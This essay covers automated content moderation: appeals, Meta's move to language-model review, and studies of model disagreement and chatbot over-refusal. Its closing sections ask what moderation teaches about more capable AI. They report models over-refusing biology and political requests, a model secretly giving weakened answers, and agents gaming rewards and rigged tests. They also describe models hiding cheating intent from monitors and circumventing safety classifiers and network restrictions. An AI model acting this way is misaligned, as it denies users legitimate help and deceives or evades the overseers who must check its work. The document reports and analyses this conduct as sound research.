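Meta's Oversight Board takes only a tiny fraction of the cases that users send it, but Meta must follow its ruling on a post unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules and filters. Meta must respond to these recommendations publicly but can reject them.

One early recommendation led to a measurable change. In October 2020, Instagram's software removed a Brazilian user's post about breast cancer symptoms because some of its photographs showed nipples, although Meta's rules allowed this for health information. Meta restored the post after the Oversight Board took the case. The Board still ruled on it, in January 2021, and recommended that Meta get better at detecting text on images so that its software could recognise posts raising awareness of breast cancer.

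Meta improved how Instagram identified such posts. The Board later reported that over 30 days in early 2023, the improvements helped send human reviewers 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed. So a dispute over one post changed how Meta handled thousands of other people's posts. The figure doesn't measure how many of the 2,500 the reviewers left up, or how many similar posts the software still removed.

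The Board also got Meta to drop its blanket ban on the word "shaheed". It has had less success getting Meta to disclose information, such as the error rates of the matching banks involved in the police cartoon case.

### Objections to appeals

All these procedures leave the work to the person the filter wronged. Appeals Centre Europe took an average of 65 days to reach a decision, which is too late for a post about a protest or an election to be useful. An appeal can still clear a penalty from an account, which matters if penalties accumulate. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), written for EFF, makes eight recommendations to companies and lawmakers, including prompt appeals. Faster appeals would reduce the burden but not remove it, so it is better to avoid the mistake. EFF's first recommendation is that automation should help human moderators, not replace them.

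Silent removals are harder to deal with because users don't know there is anything to appeal. The EU's requirement that platforms give reasons helps if they obey it, and since March 2026 Appeals Centre Europe has accepted disputes about demoted posts. An audit that samples the operator's own records can include removals that users never noticed.

An appeal may also go back to the classifier that made the mistake, which will usually give the same text the same score, so the appeal fails. EU law therefore forbids purely automated decisions on complaints, and EFF wants human moderators to decide all appeals. But moderators can repeat the error, especially if they see only the post and the filter's decision. EFF also wants users to be able to provide context, for example that an insult was a joke between friends. This seems at least as important as human review.

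People who appeal are not a representative sample of the people filters wrongly silence. Appeals Centre Europe received the most eligible disputes per head from Belgium, Lithuania, Cyprus, Malta and Slovakia. Worse moderation in these countries is unlikely to be the full explanation. Two of the three groups that filed disputes in bulk are based in Belgium and Slovakia, which probably explains part of those two countries' lead. An operator that fixed its filter only where people complained would neglect users who don't know their rights or don't write well in the languages of the complaint form. Operators can avoid this by using appeals to find mistakes and random samples to estimate how common mistakes are. EFF asks companies for regular bias audits, with particular attention to marginalised communities, conflict zones and languages with little training data.

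Making appeals easier also helps spammers. In the earlier example of a million posts, the filter correctly removed 9,000 and wrongly removed 19,800. Suppose that half of the rule-breakers appeal, because spammers can automate the process, but only one in 20 of the innocent authors does. Reviewers then receive 4,500 appeals from rule-breakers and 990 from innocent authors, even though most of the removals were mistakes. EU law partly addresses this by not requiring platforms to give a statement of reasons for deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, and by requiring them to suspend the handling of complaints from people who frequently submit obviously unfounded ones. Both rules depend on identifying spammers correctly, and the filter may already have made that mistake.

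A refundable fee would also discourage bad appeals, and the Act allows dispute bodies to charge users a small fee. Competition among the bodies has eliminated these fees, because users prefer bodies that charge nothing. Hungary's body charged about €10 until its regulator cut the fee to zero in March 2026. A fee would also discourage some honest users, particularly those who have had only a comment removed.

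### Which remedies correct the filter?

| Remedy | Effect on the single decision | Evidence that it corrects the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance before posting | The author can reword the post | None, because the rule stays the same |
| Notice and reasons | The author can decide whether to appeal | None |
| Internal appeal | The platform restores the post if the appeal succeeds | Meta can pause a matching-bank entry after several successful appeals |
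| Outside dispute body | The platform restores the post if it accepts the decision | A laboratory experiment under different rules |
| Oversight Board | Meta must obey, but the Board takes few cases | Measured for breast cancer posts |
| Audit of random removals | Helps only the authors in the sample | Meta reports fewer mistakes after changing its systems |
| Public logs | None directly | They reveal errors, but whether moderators then fix their filters is unmeasured |

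Internal appeals correct a filter only if the platform uses their outcomes to change it. Meta's "appeals circuit breaker" does this for matching banks, where all the removals caused by one entry involve the same picture. With a classifier, each successful appeal concerns a different post, so an engineer has to work out what the posts have in common before changing the classifier.

The experiment on dispute bodies gives some reason to think that outside review could make filters more accurate. According to Tech Policy Press, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec had people play a game in 2018 and 2019 that simulated content moderation, and the platforms' decisions became more accurate when players could appeal to an outside body. In that game, however, the body's decisions were binding and the complainant paid a fee. The platform had to refund the fee and pay the body only if the complaint succeeded.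 The article was written by people who work with an industry group representing platforms, which would benefit from a return to that arrangement, but its point about incentives is sound.

Under the threshold formula, an operator that bears only 1 of the 10 units lost to a wrongful removal does best by removing every post that scores above 0.09. Suppose one in 20 wrongly silenced people wins a dispute, and the operator loses 180 units each time. The operator then loses an average of 1 + 180/20 = 10 units per wrongful removal, and its best threshold returns to 0.5.

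If the operator pays the same fee whoever wins a dispute, and rule-breakers dispute their removals as often as other users, every removal costs an extra 9 units. The operator then does best by removing only posts that are at least 91% likely to break the rules. It removes fewer legitimate posts but leaves up many more violations, and its fees don't fall when it replaces a wrongful removal with a correct one. In practice, platforms also pay when users dispute a refusal to remove something, which makes the effect more complicated.

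Audits are probably the best way to correct filters at scale. After Meta switched off faulty systems and raised thresholds, it reported a 75% fall in mistakes in the United States, far more than individual appeals could plausibly achieve. But the people affected had no part in Meta's audits.

Users sometimes influence the rule itself, but mostly by protesting. Breast cancer patients got AOL to lift its ban on a word, and programmers got the moderators of r/opensource to reconsider their requirements. Both groups were large enough to draw attention and knew which rule had blocked them. A newcomer whose first post is filtered out by a karma requirement doesn't know about the rule or who else it has blocked.

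## Do language models make better moderators?

Several companies hope that general-purpose language models will make fewer mistakes for users to appeal, because a model can compare a whole post with a written rule instead of looking for a word. Models avoid some of the errors that word lists make. It is harder to say how many errors they make themselves, because the companies using them have published little and the most relevant outside test used models that are now old.

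### From word lists to written policies

A language model processes a whole sentence, so it can distinguish a teacher explaining a slur from someone using it as an insult. Its output can also identify which rule a post broke. An operator can change a rule by rewriting a paragraph rather than collecting thousands of newly labelled examples.

There is some evidence that using language models reduces wrongful removals. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, had seven systems score friendly sentences about 125 groups, on a scale where 1 means certainly hateful. When the sentences contained no slurs, five of the systems, including all four general-purpose language models, gave average scores below 0.02. In the audit of Twitch's AutoMod, the filter blocked 89.5% of the harmless sentences at its middle setting. The two tests used different sentences, but the difference in results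 is large.

A model's explanations are less reliable than they look. It can produce a fluent explanation for a mistaken removal, and a user who finds it convincing may not appeal.

People still write the policy. A language model that followed Meta's old rule on "shaheed" perfectly would have deleted the reporter's post. People also choose what information the model receives. A model given a reply without the surrounding conversation can't detect that two friends are joking. The results depend on the wording of the instructions too. *The Gray Area* tested 11 versions of a prompt, and one small model's scores varied across them with a standard deviation of 0.07, more than the gap between the best and worst of the six models tested on uncontroversial decisions.

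If a model returns a score, the operator still sets the threshold and faces the same temptation to remove too much. If it answers only yes or no, the threshold is hidden inside the model. Fasching and Lelkes estimated these thresholds by comparing each model's scores with its yes-or-no answers, and found that they varied by target group.

### Meta's replacement of human reviewers

Meta has used classifiers for years, while contractors from companies such as Accenture reviewed posts by hand. In March 2026 it announced that it would rely less on contractors and more on advanced AI. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) described this AI as tools built on large language models. Meta (2026) promised to deploy the tools only where they had consistently outperformed its existing methods. It said people would still make the most serious decisions,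 such as those on appeals against disabled accounts.

Meta reported early results in which one system caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as the company's review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. The new systems also work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta previously covered about 80 languages.

Hutchinson (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI was handling half of Meta's review tasks by June and that the company wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) puts the goal at more than 90%, and only for specific content formats. These percentages don't cover all of Meta's moderation, much of which was already automated. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review*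 (2026) describes the change as rerouting requests for human review to language models.

Meta says that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people, on average, and found 10% more violations. It gave these figures in reply to a Guardian report of 25 November 2026, in which employees gave a much less favourable account, summarised in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). They said the systems often take down posts they shouldn't and handle nuance poorly, particularly in languages other than English. Some teams have reportedly shrunk to half or two-thirds of their former size, and one employee trying to raise a problem found that the teams responsible no longer existed. Users also reportedly find it harder to get a mistake fixed.

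### What the 13% leaves out

Meta and its employees could both be right. An average can improve while results for some users get worse, as in this invented example.

| Language of the post | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by the model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely spoken | 900 | 720 | −20% |
| Less widely spoken | 100 | 150 | +50% |
| All | 1,000 | 870 | −13% |

An employee who handled complaints in the second group would see a system that was failing.

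The 13% cut could also refer to either the rate of mistakes or their total number. If it is a rate, and cheap review leads Meta to check twice as many posts, the number of mistakes would rise by 74%. Even if the volume stayed constant, the cut would only lower the share of Facebook's removals that are wrong from roughly 10%, its level in late 2025, to about 8.7%.

It is also unclear which people Meta compared the model with. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains that the company compares a system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deploying it. If the model made 13% fewer mistakes than those reviewers, the result is impressive. But Meta may have used the experienced reviewers' decisions as the answer key and measured the model against ordinary contractors working quickly. In that case the model had to meet a lower standard, and its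 correct decisions would have been counted as mistakes whenever the experts were wrong.

To settle the matter, Meta would need to have both the model and the reviewers it is replacing judge the same random sample of posts in each language and category, with the same information. A panel that didn't know who had made each decision would then judge which decisions were correct. Meta would have to publish wrongful removals and missed violations separately, since a system could make fewer mistakes in total by missing far fewer violations while wrongly removing more posts.

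That test would still cover only first decisions. Suppose human reviewers wrongly removed 1,000 posts and colleagues later restored 300, leaving 700 down. If the model wrongly removes 870 and a smaller staff restores only 100, 770 stay down. Wrongful removals would fall by 13%, but the number never reversed would rise by 10%.

### Six models and Reddit's moderators

*The Gray Area* tested language models on decisions that moderators had made. The researchers drew 1,000 cases from each of their 24 Reddit communities. Moderators or bots had disputed half of the cases, and half of both the disputed and undisputed cases had ended in removal. The researchers gave six models the comment and the community's name, description and rules, and asked them to approve or remove the comment. They treated the last action in the log as the right answer.

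The researchers scored the models by macro-F1. An F1 score combines precision with recall, the share of relevant cases that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 score for removals and the F1 score for approvals, so a model can't score well by always giving the same answer. When half the cases are removals, a model that always answers "remove" scores 0.33, a coin toss scores about 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1.

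| Model | Undisputed, people only | Disputed, bot involved | Disputed, people only | Undisputed, bot involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Llama 8B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Even the best score, 0.61, is closer to a coin toss than to perfect agreement. The models did nearly as well on disputes involving a bot as on undisputed human decisions. In most of those disputes, a person had reversed a bot's removal. The models did worse where people disagreed with one another. Some of that gap may be an artefact, because the researchers balanced approvals and removals across the whole sample but not necessarily within each column, and an uneven mix lowers the score expected from guessing.

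Something other than the models' reading ability seems to have kept the scores low, since Llama 70B is almost nine times the size of Llama 8B yet did hardly any better on undisputed human decisions. The models may have lacked necessary information, because they were given neither the rest of the thread nor the author's history. The moderators may also have been inconsistent. One removed comment began "Glad to see we're on our way back up!", and nothing in its text explains the removal. The study also cites earlier work by Kumar and colleagues in which models that received a community's rules detected violations with high accuracy, so the results depend heavily on how models are tested.

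The researchers argue that better models may not be enough, because disputed cases are intrinsically hard. Their measure of difficulty supports this less strongly than it seems to, because it records how well a single model from 2019, RoBERTa-large, could predict the outcome from the text. All six language models in the main test are also well behind the best available in late 2026. A stronger model might recognise sarcasm that these missed, but it would still lack any conversation that wasn't included in its input.

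### Can a model repair a word filter?

The mistakes that moderators reverse most often are also among the easiest for a model to recognise, so an obvious use for a model is to recheck whatever a word filter catches. Whether the model's decision should be final depends on its accuracy. The scores in the Reddit test correspond very roughly to a model that is right 60% of the time. If a word filter removed 1,000 comments, of which 300 were harmless, a model with that accuracy would make about 400 mistakes when rechecking them, compared with the filter's 300.

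| | Model right 60% of the time | Model right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments restored | 180 of 300 | 285 of 300 |
| Rule-breaking comments restored | 280 of 700 | 35 of 700 |

The weaker model would restore more abuse than legitimate speech. Moderators could still use it to decide which removals to recheck, but only 39% of the comments it picked would be harmless, compared with 30% of a random selection. The stronger model could safely overrule the word list in most communities.

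Llama 70B also agreed with moderators slightly less often when they approved a disputed comment than when they removed one. The odds of agreement were about 15% lower, after controlling for the clarity of the text, the topic and the moderator's experience. An operator who wanted to use a model to restore legitimate posts would need to check it for a bias toward removal.

When moderators disagree with one another, a model can't give the right answer because the community hasn't settled on one. The researchers suggest sending these cases to several moderators or to more experienced ones.

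### Rules Hub and Reddit's moderators

Reddit is already moving enforcement from word lists to language models through Rules Hub, which judges posts by a rule's intent. Many of its volunteer moderators are unconvinced. Scott's news brief *Reddit mods* quotes one who called AutoModerator "load bearing" and said Rules Hub could enforce only two of their community's eight rules. Reddit's vice president of community conceded that Rules Hub was "not even close" to replacing AutoModerator, but said the goal was still to move communities to it.

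One community's count is weak evidence of how Rules Hub performs elsewhere, or of how accurate it is on the rules it does cover. But the complaint reflects a real difference between the tools. A rule that titles must end with a question mark needs no judgement, and a few lines of AutoModerator code will enforce it the same way every time. Posters can also learn exactly how to satisfy such a rule, but they may have to guess what to change when a model finds their post contrary to a rule's "intent".

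Newcomers could gain the most from moderation by language models. Reddit wants its communities to rely less on account-age and karma requirements, and a model that read new users' posts could let most of them through. But moderators use the same requirements to stop spammers and people evading bans, whose first posts may look ordinary. In those cases, the age of the account may be more informative than anything in the text.

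### How far do models disagree?

Fasching and Lelkes gave seven systems the same 958,500 hateful sentences. They built each sentence from a template that combined "all" or "some" with one of the 125 groups and a hostile phrase, and usually added a call for exclusion or violence. Only the name of the group changed from one set of sentences to the next, so they could compare how each system treated different targets. The table shows average scores for two groups.

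| System | "Woke people" | "Christians" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Perspective | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.42 | 0.81 |

OpenAI's service gave the lowest average of the six for one group and the second highest for the other. For 98 of the 125 groups, the seven systems' average scores had a standard deviation above 0.2.

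Comparing raw scores exaggerates how much the systems disagree about what to remove, because each system has its own scale. Mistral's service flagged text scoring above about 0.63, while OpenAI's flagged it from about 0.40. Both would flag a sentence that scored 0.65 on Mistral's scale and 0.42 on OpenAI's, despite the gap between the scores.

Some differences are too large for that explanation. For positive statements about "alt-right members", Mistral's service gave an average score of 0.957 and GPT-4o gave 0.000. When a sentence praised black people but referred to them by a slur, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored it between 0.855 and 0.998, and OpenAI's service between 0.018 and 0.142. The slur seems to have decided Claude's score, much as it would with a word list, while the friendly sentiment counted for more in OpenAI's.

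The right answer in each case depends on the site's policy. A site that forbids praise of extremist groups would want Mistral's answer on the alt-right, and a site that allows people to reclaim slurs might prefer OpenAI's on the second example. Fasching and Lelkes gave the language models no definition of hate speech, to reveal the models' own assumptions. A detailed policy would probably make the systems agree more, but the experiment can't show how much more. The models also date from 2024, and template sentences lack the context that language models are supposed to be good at using.

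A model's general training also affects how it moderates. Selvaganapathy and Nasim's *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* compared models with extensive safety training to "uncensored" models with little. The safety-trained models identified hate speech correctly 69.0% of the time by a strict measure, compared with 64.1% for the uncensored ones. A website that picks a model for its price or speed therefore also adopts that model's judgements about speech, which the website may never have examined.

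### One model on every site

When moderation systems disagree, the same post can survive on one site and disappear from another. This is unfair in one sense, but it also gives people somewhere else to post. Suppose that five sites each wrongly remove 10% of the harmless posts about some topic. If their errors are independent, only one of these posts in 100,000 will be blocked on all five sites. If all five use the same model with the same instructions, one in ten will be. Each site's error rate is 10% in both cases, so measuring it would not reveal the difference.

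Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. The results from Fasching and Lelkes suggest that suppliers still differ a lot, but suppliers also share some faults. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, LGBTQ terms raised the hate score in all five commercial services, so a website couldn't have escaped that bias by switching between them. Sites can also give the same model different policies. This helps when they want different rules, but if the model misinterprets a dialect, it will do so under any policy.

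The same thing can happen within a company. A second human reviewer may catch the first one's mistake, but running the same model again will usually give the same result.

Uniform errors are at least easier to find and fix, because an auditor can probe one model thoroughly and a correction then reaches every site that uses it. Fasching and Lelkes regard inconsistency as the main problem and recommend shared benchmarks and combinations of several models. Combining models would cancel out some of the errors peculiar to one model, but not errors they all share. It is not known how often people already encounter the same model's mistakes on several sites, partly because sites rarely disclose which model they use.

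### The Oversight Board's inquiry

On 1 October 2026 Meta's Oversight Board opened an inquiry into language models as moderators, to produce guidance for the whole industry. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists the benefits the Board hopes for, including fewer wrongful removals, better explanations, less traumatic work for reviewers and better moderation in languages with little training data. It also lists known weaknesses, such as bias, invented facts and trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language. The Board is unsure whether such systems can be trusted in a crisis.

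The Board asked the public how language models compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when a model should pass a case to a person, and how outsiders could test and audit these systems. The 13% figure leaves these questions largely unanswered. The Board may be better placed than most to answer them because Meta has given it early access to the new enforcement system. But that access is confidential, so outsiders may have to take some of the Board's conclusions on trust.

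An audit is also becoming more important because Meta announced in March that AI tools would help it estimate how common violations are, beginning with its next reports. If the enforcement tool and the measurement tool both miss a coded insult, the insult will stay up and the estimate won't include it. The Board could test for this by having people label a random sample of posts without seeing either tool's labels.

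## What does this case show about more capable AI systems?

The argument from moderation filters to stronger AI systems has four premises:

1. A filter's objective omits some cost of its errors, or gives that cost too little weight.
2. The people who bear the cost seldom reach anyone who could change the objective.
3. The figures that operators watch don't show the cost.
4. These three conditions can also hold for more capable systems.

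If all four are true, a company could run a far more capable system that keeps harming some group while everyone at the company believes it works well. We can't learn from filters alone how often this happens, or whether the harm grows as systems become more capable.

The evidence on filters supports the first three premises unevenly. On the first, speakers bear most of the loss from a wrongful removal, which lowers the threshold that best serves the operator, but some errors, such as AOL's block on Scunthorpe, have nothing to do with neglecting that loss. The second premise holds best for silent removals and newcomers, and least well for groups that can organise a protest. The third described most large platforms until recently, but an operator can make it false within a week by having people recheck 1,000 random removals. The fourth premise is the hardest to establish, and chatbots offer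 a way to test it.

### Chatbots that refuse legitimate requests

A chatbot that refuses a request its developer's rules allow makes a mistake much like a wrongful removal. Some refusals come from the model itself, which developers train to decline dangerous requests. Others come from a safety classifier, a smaller system that checks the conversation and intervenes when it detects a restricted subject.

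Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company released Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with such classifiers blocking almost all biology questions, because it feared that someone could use the model to develop a biological weapon. It expected to block many legitimate users too. When a classifier blocks a question, a less capable model answers instead, and the user can see the switch.

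The threshold rule shows why a careful developer might do this. If helping an attacker is 10,000 times as bad as giving a student a weaker answer, the best threshold is 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. The classifier should then block even a question that is 99.9% likely to be innocent. The ratio is invented, but any ratio of that size justifies very many false positives.

In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. If the new version still catches everything in scope that the old one did, at least 85% of the earlier fallbacks were unnecessary. This is a rough estimate, since Anthropic confirmed only that the new version would "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research.

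*Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports two outside measurements of the original safeguards. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that the model fell back in about 8% of tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Both figures come from benchmarks, which contain far more science than ordinary conversations. Most of the wrongful refusals probably came from the classifiers, since Anthropic found that the model itself very rarely refused harmless prompts in areas such as user wellbeing and bias.

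Stricter safeguards often block more legitimate requests. A new cybersecurity classifier for Fable 5 blocked one reported technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic acknowledged that it also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. In Anthropic's tests with its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but it also refused more legitimate ones. Better classifiers can reduce this problem. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, yet reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

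Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, keeps strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biomedical research. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working in either field can apply to use Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model. Because this access is for organisations, it helps a hospital more than it helps a student working alone.

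The first three premises are only weakly true of these visible fallbacks. Anthropic counts its false positives and says it wants fewer of them. The people it turns away are its own users, who can see the fallback and can complain about it or switch to a competitor.

Another restriction fitted the argument much better. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 gave some AI researchers and developers deliberately weakened answers without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Someone who receives such an answer may conclude that the model is bad at the task, and so not know there is a restriction to complain about. Critics objected that a tool should either do what a person asks or tell them that it won't.

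### Refusals on social and political topics

Outsiders can audit a chatbot more easily than they can audit Meta's removals, because anyone can send it the same request repeatedly and record the answers. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this on a regular schedule. The researchers collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics, from gun policy to censorship in China, asked models to repeat each page, and ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation service. Encyclopedia articles should rarely break a content policy, so most refusals are probably mistakes or the result of an unusually broad rule.

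| System | Pages refused or flagged, all topics | Chinese sensitive topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% |

OpenAI's moderation service mistakenly treated mentions of violence as a proxy for harmful violent content, much as filters treat slurs as a proxy for abuse. Violence was the reason for 81.5% of its flags, including one on a biographical passage about the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

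Dai and colleagues counted only explicit refusals, so GPT-5's low rate doesn't include the times it offered a "neutral" summary or a redacted version instead, which it did more often. Nor did they count it as a refusal when DeepSeek replaced a passage about Taiwan with the Chinese government's position, as it sometimes did. A developer judged on this figure could therefore improve it by making refusals harder to recognise, as the third premise would predict.

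The monitoring also picked up unannounced changes. In the second half of August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on one topic about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two pages about abortion, while Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion medication. Dai and colleagues don't claim to know what caused either change. The samples were small, with about ten pages per topic at most, and a single run can mislead. When the researchers sent GPT-4.1 a page on anti-abortion movements that it had not previously refused, it refused 75 times out of 100. It never refused a control page about skilled workers in 100 attempts.

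Repeating every request many times would give firmer results but cost more. Dai and colleagues estimate that running each model weekly for a year would cost $11,180 to $14,300 in fees, and that repeated queries could raise this a hundredfold.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested whether models refuse political criticism more often when the target government punishes it. In March 2026 the Board sent requests to ten models from six developers, in English and from an Australian internet address. The requests concerned leaders and institutions in five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). Software classified the 13,524 responses as refusals or compliance, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a test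 sample.

| Type of request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| A critical protest flyer or satirical limerick | 14% | 34% |
| A yes-or-no political opinion | 41% | 41% |
| A justification or satirical depiction of violence | 94% | 92% |

Models sometimes cited rules that they didn't apply consistently. One Claude Sonnet model refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping but fulfilled all five for a flyer criticising Donald Trump. In one of its refusals, it cited a ban on critiques of any political leader. The Board warns that such explanations aren't reliable accounts of why a model refused.

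The result covers only two kinds of request and ten places, however many responses the Board collected. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate despite its strong protections for speech, so restrictive laws can't be the whole explanation. The Board couldn't tell whether the cause was the training data, safety training or deliberate restrictions. A model might also refuse a request for a Thai protest flyer in a clumsy attempt to protect the person holding it, because it associates the flyer with a risk of prison. Constantin (2026) notes in *AI models may be stifling political speech, a study warns* that Meta, one of the developers tested, funds the Board.

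These refusals satisfy the second premise better than the biology fallbacks do. A Thai exile who is refused a flyer doesn't know that the model would have written one about King Charles. Individual complaints are unlikely to reveal this disparity, because it appears only when someone compares many requests. The three conditions can therefore hold for a more capable system such as a chatbot, though how far they hold varies a great deal with the type of refusal.

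### What happens when a stronger system pursues a bad proxy?

A language model that moderates posts usually gets more accurate as it becomes more capable, because its developers use the extra ability to measure rule-breaking. A system that learns by pursuing a reward can instead use extra ability to earn the reward in ways its designers didn't intend. The two cases therefore lead to opposite expectations about whether greater capability makes the effects of a misspecified objective better or worse.

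Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested the second case in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents on nine faulty rewards in four simulated settings, varying factors such as the size of the agent's neural network and how long it trained. In one setting, cars had to merge onto a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Agents with smaller networks let the merging car join the traffic, but those with larger networks stopped it on the slip road, so the many cars already on the motorway kept moving fast. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the stopped car never finished its journey.

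More capable agents often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true goal, sometimes after an abrupt change in behaviour. The stranded car is like a small group of silenced users whose absence hardly affects a forum's total activity. But the agent found its strategy by searching for reward, whereas moderation filters don't learn to silence newcomers as a way to improve their score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied language models trained against a reward model, which is a system that predicts how people would rate an answer. To measure the true goal cheaply, they let one large reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised answers against the imitations. For one method, which generates many answers and picks the highest scorer, the true score followed

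*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *d* measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from the original model's, and *α* and *β* are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks when *d* is *α*/(2*β*). If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25, for example, the true score rises to 1 at a distance of 2 and returns to zero at a distance of 4, while the imitation's score keeps rising. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem.

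Two experiments bear on this question, though neither used anything like a current AI agent. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding models tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by breaking the instructions. Stronger models generally cheated more, and GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks in one version. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes penalising a model whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under heavy training, the model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating, so its reasoning became a less informative measure of bad behaviour after that measure was added to the objective.

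Such behaviour also occurs outside experiments, though rarely. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Claude Opus 5 and found that the model occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, tried to access a service illegitimately. It did so to finish the user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic found no malicious actions or attempts to evade oversight. Even a rate of 0.01% would mean 10,000 incidents in 100 million completions.

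### Where the comparison fails

A word list behaves the same way in an audit as in ordinary use because it has no plans, doesn't seek influence and can't tell who is checking its work. A random sample of its decisions therefore gives a fair estimate of its errors, which is why the audit of 1,000 removals works well. The same kind of audit may not work for a system that can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

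cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines the company's figures on this. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge scored how far each transcript showed the model treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a real choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 got a score of 6 or more out of 10 in 43% of its automated audits, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The essay complains that Anthropic gave little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that, readers can't tell whether the audits made the model look better or worse than it is, or by how much.

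The causes of the errors also differ. Most of a filter's mistakes come from relying on crude features, such as a word or an account's age, and reading the whole sentence prevents many of them. The errors with the merging car and the rigged coding tests had a different cause, and a more capable system could make such errors worse. A developer who generalized from moderation might wrongly expect the problem to shrink as models improve.

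Platforms can usually reverse a single removal, though sometimes too late to be useful. An AI agent that controls money, software or laboratory equipment can take actions that nobody can reverse, so its operators can't always rely on learning from mistakes, as filter operators can.

People can also usually judge whether a removal was right by reading the post and the rule. Moderators disagree about some posts, but mostly over values or missing context. With a very long program or a new scientific design, reviewers may not be able to tell a good result from a subtly bad one. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a widely cited research agenda, lists a related difficulty among its five problems. It is called "scalable oversight" and concerns how to supervise a system when checking its work takes too much time or money to do often.

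All four differences mean that the filter case could understate the danger from more capable systems. But the case could also overstate it, because leading developers test their models before release and monitor them afterwards, while many forum moderators have never checked a random sample of their filters' decisions.

### Are everyday failures good evidence for AI safety?

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) argue that safety researchers should test their concepts against real failures. They matched three problems from the 2016 agenda to actual cases and found that the agenda's terms left out much of what went wrong. In two fatal crashes of automated cars, for instance, federal investigators blamed weak supervision and overreliance more than faults in the software.

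In another of their cases, privacy laws kept IBM's Watson system for cancer care from using patient records, so its developers trained it on a proxy, medical guidelines and journal articles. A cancer centre in Texas put $62 million into the project. When regulators approved a new drug based on only 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, doctors revised their guidelines, but Watson's recommendations didn't change. When the project closed, no doctor had trusted Watson enough to use it on patients.

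The 2016 agenda defines an accident as a harmful and unexpected result from a system designed for a different purpose. Raji and Dobbe object that this definition considers only the designer's intentions. A system can serve its designer well while harming everyone else, so they call for ways for affected communities to dissent. Meta's deletions of posts containing "shaheed" would not count as accidents under the agenda's definition, because the filters were following the company's rule.

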